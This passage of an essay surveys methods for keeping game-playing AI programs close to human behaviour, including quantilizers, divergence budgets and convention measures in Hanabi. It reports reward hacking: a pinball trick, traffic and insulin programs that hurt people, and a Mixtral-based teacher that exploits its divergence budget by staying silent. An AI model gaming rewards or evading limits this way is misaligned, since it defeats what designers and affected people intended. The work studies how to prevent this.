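Suppose people play the best move once in 10,000 times and the second-best move 30% of the time. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer plays the best move 1% of the time and the second-best 99% of the time. But if people played the best move at least 1% of the time, the quantilizer would always play it.

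The bound on each action also bounds harm. If action $a$ does harm $c(a)$, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does at most 100 times as much harm on average as people do. This guarantee is useful only if people do very little harm, and it holds for a single choice. Over two choices the factor can reach 10,000, and over a long game it grows too large for the guarantee to help. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behaved poorly in repeated games, and that the results depend heavily on which human actions the designer starts from.

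A designer can restore the guarantee by treating a whole game as one choice and sampling from the best 1% of human games. The program then can't play better on average than the humans did in those games, so this version rules out superhuman play.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested this version on a legal but odd trick. In the Atari game Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely by repeatedly nudging the table. A program trained to maximise the score learned to do this. Carey counted the trick as unwanted and trained networks to copy the highest-scoring of 380 recorded human games. By Carey's measure, these networks did better than the score-maximising program but somewhat worse than a network trained to copy all the games.

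The quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation in only one of Carey's three tests, the one with a simulated hopping robot. The networks copied the games imperfectly, which may have hidden some of the benefit. But the theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball test, so the lack of a clear improvement there is disappointing.

Randomness is still an advantage of Taylor's rule. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a program that subtracts a penalty for rarity from each action's score and then picks the action with the highest total. Such a program tends to settle on one action. If that action causes harm the score doesn't count, the program causes that harm every time.

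### Limiting the situations a program reaches

The worker habit passes most of the rules in the table because they apply to one decision at a time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, limit where the decisions lead. They use the *occupancy measure* $\mu$, which is roughly the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

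The sum counts the visits, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later visits less weight. They then compare the program with a reference policy, which could be human play, using the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_P\,\|\,\mu_H) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_P(s,a)^2}{\mu_H(s,a)} - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a program often enters situations that are very rare in human play. Suppose people spend a thousandth of their time with more than 80 workers, and a program spends half its time there. The KL divergence is about 4 bits and the chi-squared divergence about 249. If people spent only a millionth of their time there, the KL divergence would roughly double, to 9 bits, while the chi-squared divergence would rise about a thousandfold.

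Laidlaw and colleagues designed the limit against *reward hacking*, in which a program does well on its stated goal but worse than the reference policy on what the designer wanted. In one simulation, a program that had to raise the average speed of traffic stopped its own cars on the slip roads. The motorway flowed freely, and everyone behind those cars was stuck. The program maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_P\,\|\,\mu_H)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

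where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is its average score on the stated goal, $\sigma$ is how much that score varies under the reference policy, and $r$ is the correlation there between the stated goal and the real one. If the correlation is perfect, the penalty vanishes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same objective.

A simulation of diabetes treatment shows why a limit on actions can fail. The stated goal rewarded saving money on insulin. A program could stay close to the reference policy by giving only slightly less insulin in each dose, and still let the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. The table gives the results on the real goal in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

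| | Diabetes | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| KL limit on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared limit on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the real goal | −43.4 | −0.93 |

The comparison uses each method's best setting, which a designer couldn't identify without measuring the real goal. But the limit on situations also worked across a wider range of settings, so choosing the best settings probably doesn't explain its lead.

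The idea is hard to apply to games. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate the divergence directly, so they estimated it by training a second network to tell the program's situations from the reference policy's. In Go or StarCraft, almost every position late in a game is new, so the estimate depends on which positions the network treats as similar. A very strong program also spends much of its time winning easily, which is unusual for most people, so the limit would penalise easy wins along with the extra workers.

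A gentler version rewards a program for reaching situations that people reach. Lin describes racing programs that earned points whenever they reached a situation from a good human lap, and more if they also did what the driver had done there. Programs rewarded only for speed zigzagged on the straights and averaged 37.4 seconds a lap. The best of the programs given these points drove straight and averaged 35.5 seconds, compared with 35.4 for a professional player. When the human laps came from overcautious drivers, the average was 52 seconds, so the choice of people to imitate affected speed as well as style.

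### Ruling out what is clearly inhuman

Lin's proposal to rule out only what is clearly not human can be as simple as

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - c\cdot\mathbf{1}\{(s,a)\text{ is on the list}\},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $c$ is the size of the penalty.

Narrow rules worked best in Lin's tests. Hand-written rules against camera shaking and spinning cut these motions by at least 84% in all fourteen games. A more general rule against returning to recent situations cut them by 7% to 99%. But the general rule did not require knowledge of the controls, so it would be easier to use in a new game.

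These tests covered only movement. Lin also names psychology and social custom as sources of human-likeness, and either could add strategic rules to the list, such as a ban on shooting through a comrade. Such a list is easy to explain and still allows most original play. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and almost nobody would have thought of naval openings in Diplomacy or endless worker-building.

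Experts can also list the wrong things. If someone had asked Go players in 2015 to list moves that no strong player would make, they might well have included a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

### Why a small budget can permit a large change

In practice, floors, budgets and quantilizers use a model of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable program can exploit differences between that model and real people.

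Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitation model trained on limited data gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A program that always takes the action diverges from the model by only about 10 bits, even though its divergence from people is infinite. Training keeps the model from assigning low probabilities to what people do, but it does much less to keep the model from assigning some probability to things people never do.

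The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful model has to keep considering many explanations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any explanation of what people do, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event happens, and from then on predicts the actions that best achieve the program's goal. Until that event happens, no data can distinguish the two explanations.

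The second explanation is longer by only a fixed number of bits, which Cohen and colleagues write as

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the goal, $E$ is the event, $v\xi$ is a number that sets the target score, and $d$ is a small constant. The imitator therefore gives people changing their behaviour in this way at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight it gives to their carrying on as before. The program can wait for the event, use roughly $\Delta$ bits once, and then pursue its goal without using any more for as long as it runs.

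More data barely helps. Some simple events stop being new once the data includes them, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur increases extremely slowly as data grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their experiment used a language model, Mixtral, as both the imitation policy and the environment. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a program that started from Mixtral played the teacher. The program earned up to 1 point for each student reply, with more for replies that sounded more positive. The researchers built the program so that its divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit, either 14 or 29 bits. They had first tried penalizing divergence at a fixed rate for each word fragment, as is usual in training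 language models. Once the program found a good enough strategy, the penalty no longer mattered, and a higher rate stopped it from learning at all.

With a limit of 29 bits, the program learned to stay silent. An empty message from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, so the program collected a steady reward while both sides said nothing. It used most of its 29 bits on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence and each further one used almost none. The program also changed its line spacing to fit more turns into the conversation. A limit of 14 bits was too tight for complete silence, but the program moved as far towards it as it could. An automated judge preferred the ordinary Mixtral teacher to the 29-bit program in 89% of comparisons.

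A total of 29 bits over a conversation of 256 word fragments averages about 0.11 bits per fragment, close to the 0.13 bits per move for a single Move 37. Longer conversations lowered the average further, but the 29-bit program was then silent for an even larger share of the time. The limit that matters is therefore the one on the total, and even a modest total can allow a permanent change.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral is far from their ideal imitator, and that silence was simple, but not for the reason their theory gives. The result is still relevant to games because it shows an imitation policy adjusting to strange behaviour once that behaviour has begun. Diplodocus could have escaped its penalty in the same way when it played Germany as a naval power.

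Their remedy is to regularise towards a pessimistic model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour gives it. If three explanations put an action at 10%, 2% and zero, the model gives it zero, and the program can never take it. They prove that, with high probability, a program within its budget by this measure is also within it when compared with the real people. The model's probabilities no longer add up to one, and with the remaining probability the program asks a person for help. No one yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently, and a program in the middle of a match has nobody to ask. It could fall back on plain imitation, but it would then play somewhat less well.

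### Strangeness as something missing

Every rule so far penalises a program for doing things people don't do, but a program can also seem strange because it never does something people do all the time.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players take turns giving one another a limited number of hints about colour or number, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. A hint can convey more than its literal content if the partners share a convention about what it means.

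Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much players rely on such conventions. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards. They then took

$$\text{convention gap} = \text{predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}.$$

Researchers compared 425 human games with five levels of a program. The lowest level had learned to take hints literally, and each higher level had learned to read more into the play of the level below. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest, compared with 26.2 for people.

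Most of the difference between people and the strongest program came from one kind of play, the *finesse*, in which a player hints about one card to get a partner to play a different one. When people played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about another card, the chance of failure based only on the literal meaning of the hints was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Plays that followed a colour hint about another card made up 2.6% of human plays and 0.3% of the program's.

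This didn't make the program weaker. It averaged 24.2 points out of 25 with copies of itself, compared with 18.5 in the human games. The people came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they are not typical players either. But the program would probably ignore a finesse from one of them.

None of the rules in the table would catch this. If people make such a play 2.6% of the time and a program never does, the program's divergence from people is only about 0.04 bits per play. The divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H\,\|\,\pi_P)$, is infinite. A designer who wants a program to have human habits as well as lack inhuman ones has to limit the divergence in both directions.

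The study also shows how a ban can fail to achieve its aim. Fukushima and Puphal stopped the strongest program from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, which was the program's most important convention. Many of those plays came a turn or more later instead. The share of plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the average score fell by only two points. The program was not retrained under the ban, and with retraining it might have found an even better way round it.

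### Contests: is strategy the thing being tested?

DeepMind and OpenAI limited how their programs saw or acted in matches against people, and Musk proposed to do the same, but none of them restricted which legal strategies a program could choose during play. None of them argued fully for leaving strategy unrestricted, so the case below is reconstructed from their practice.

People hold such matches to find out who makes better decisions. If the organisers forbid a program's best decisions because people wouldn't have made them, they settle the question in advance. The rule would also be hard to apply fairly. If it covered both players, it would have disallowed Lee Sedol's Move 78, which had the same estimated odds of being played by a human as AlphaGo's Move 37. If it covered only the program, only Lee would have been allowed to invent something new.

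AlphaStar's massed Stalkers are a reason for better mechanical limits rather than a limit on strategy. They probably needed its superhuman control, so leaving its strategy free rewarded its speed. This supports the objection that strategy is never completely separate from mechanics. But a limit on strategy could not have forbidden the Stalkers without also forbidding AlphaStar's extra workers, which MaNa could copy.

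A more serious difficulty is that a program can win partly because its style is new to its opponents, while it may have learned from millions of human games. Organisers can deal with this by publishing the program's games beforehand, much as the professionals who played Libratus were shown the cards it had held every evening. The case for not limiting strategy therefore seems sound for contests, but it doesn't apply to a program that people want as a partner or a stand-in for a human opponent.

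### Partners: does cooperation require human strategies?

Jacob and colleagues argue for limiting strategy. Programs that learn by themselves play differently from people, which they call a serious problem wherever the two have to cooperate. Their example is a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Drivers have conventions about who goes first, and a car that has worked out a different but equally good convention with copies of itself will cause accidents. They add that even in purely competitive games, people find it hard to understand and learn from alien play.

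DORA's mediocre results in seven-player Diplomacy support them. The limit needn't make a program weak, either. In Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues found that a search kept close to human play predicted people's moves at least as well as imitation did and scored much higher.

But human conventions are only one way to coordinate. A finesse in Hanabi makes no sense if taken literally, and players understand it because somebody taught them. People could learn a program's conventions the same way if its designers wrote them down. This would work for a regular partner in a card game, but not at a junction, where the other drivers are strangers who have had no chance to learn the conventions. The need for a limit on strategy therefore depends on how much time people have to get to know the program.

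A limit also can't guarantee cooperation, since people also attack players who trust them. Reviewers found Diplodocus human-like, and it still attacked Zijlstra as soon as he trusted it.

### Should designers limit risk or surprise instead?

Taylor, Carey, Laidlaw and Cohen all use the behaviour of people, or of some other trusted policy, to prevent bad outcomes. They do not object to strangeness itself. On this view, a limit on strangeness is a poor substitute for a limit on harm, because it penalises a brilliant move as heavily as an equally rare blunder and permits disastrous moves if they are common.

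In games, designers can often limit the risk directly. Zijlstra's main objection to Diplodocus's opening was that it sometimes ruined a good game. A designer who agreed could require the program to keep the chance of a very low score below, for example, 5%. The program could play any strategy within that limit, however original, and the designer wouldn't need a model of human play to enforce it.

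But somebody has to know which outcomes are bad. The program that shot its comrade took no risk by its own measure, because it won. Human habits help because they reflect concerns that the designer forgot to write down. *when to use quantilization* makes it a condition of Taylor's method that everything important is either in the stated goal or in what people normally do. In chess and Go, the result of the game covers nearly everything players care about, so human habits add little. They add much more in games where players care about things that don't affect the score, such as their comrades or their reputation.

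A limit could also aim for predictability. The practice of Hanabi players suggests this aim, though they don't present it as a view about programs. They let a partner do something very unusual as long as the other player knows what to expect. The relevant measure would be a move's surprisal for the person at the table, which falls as that person learns, rather than its surprisal under a model of the average player. This standard is attractive for partners but would be self-defeating in competitive games, because a poker player whose bluffs the opponent can predict loses money.

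### What would a limit cost in discoveries?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives the best reason not to limit strategy at all. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, he describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries", in which a program tries something, keeps it if it works, and builds on it. A penalty for leaving human play would apply at every step, so it might remove early discoveries that later ones depend on. The program would then lose much more than the few rare moves that the limit visibly forbids. MIRI accepts part of this argument, saying that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems. Cohen and colleagues also concede that their method could hold back superhuman performance.

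Pushing a program towards human play doesn't always stop it from finding new strategies, however. AlphaStar learned almost nothing without human data, and the version that built extra workers had started by imitating people. In a game as complicated as StarCraft, human strategies may be the only practical place to start.

Designers can also limit the program when it plays but not while it trains. An unrestricted version can look for new strategies while a restricted version plays with people. Once people adopt a new strategy, the restricted version can use it too, provided its model of human play learns from recent games.

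This arrangement has its own drawback, which is that players would learn new strategies later. Lee Sedol's contemporaries learned about the fifth-line shoulder hit because AlphaGo played it against him in public, and MaNa learned about building extra workers by losing to a program that built them. If both programs had played under a limit, players would not have learned these ideas until somebody published the unrestricted games and persuaded them to study the games.

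Someone would also have to sort the breakthroughs from the exploits in those games, since the same optimisation produces both, as Dharna and colleagues point out. In Go, a player can test a new move against a strong program. But the score can't be used to test a strategy like the silent teacher's, because the score is what made silence attractive.
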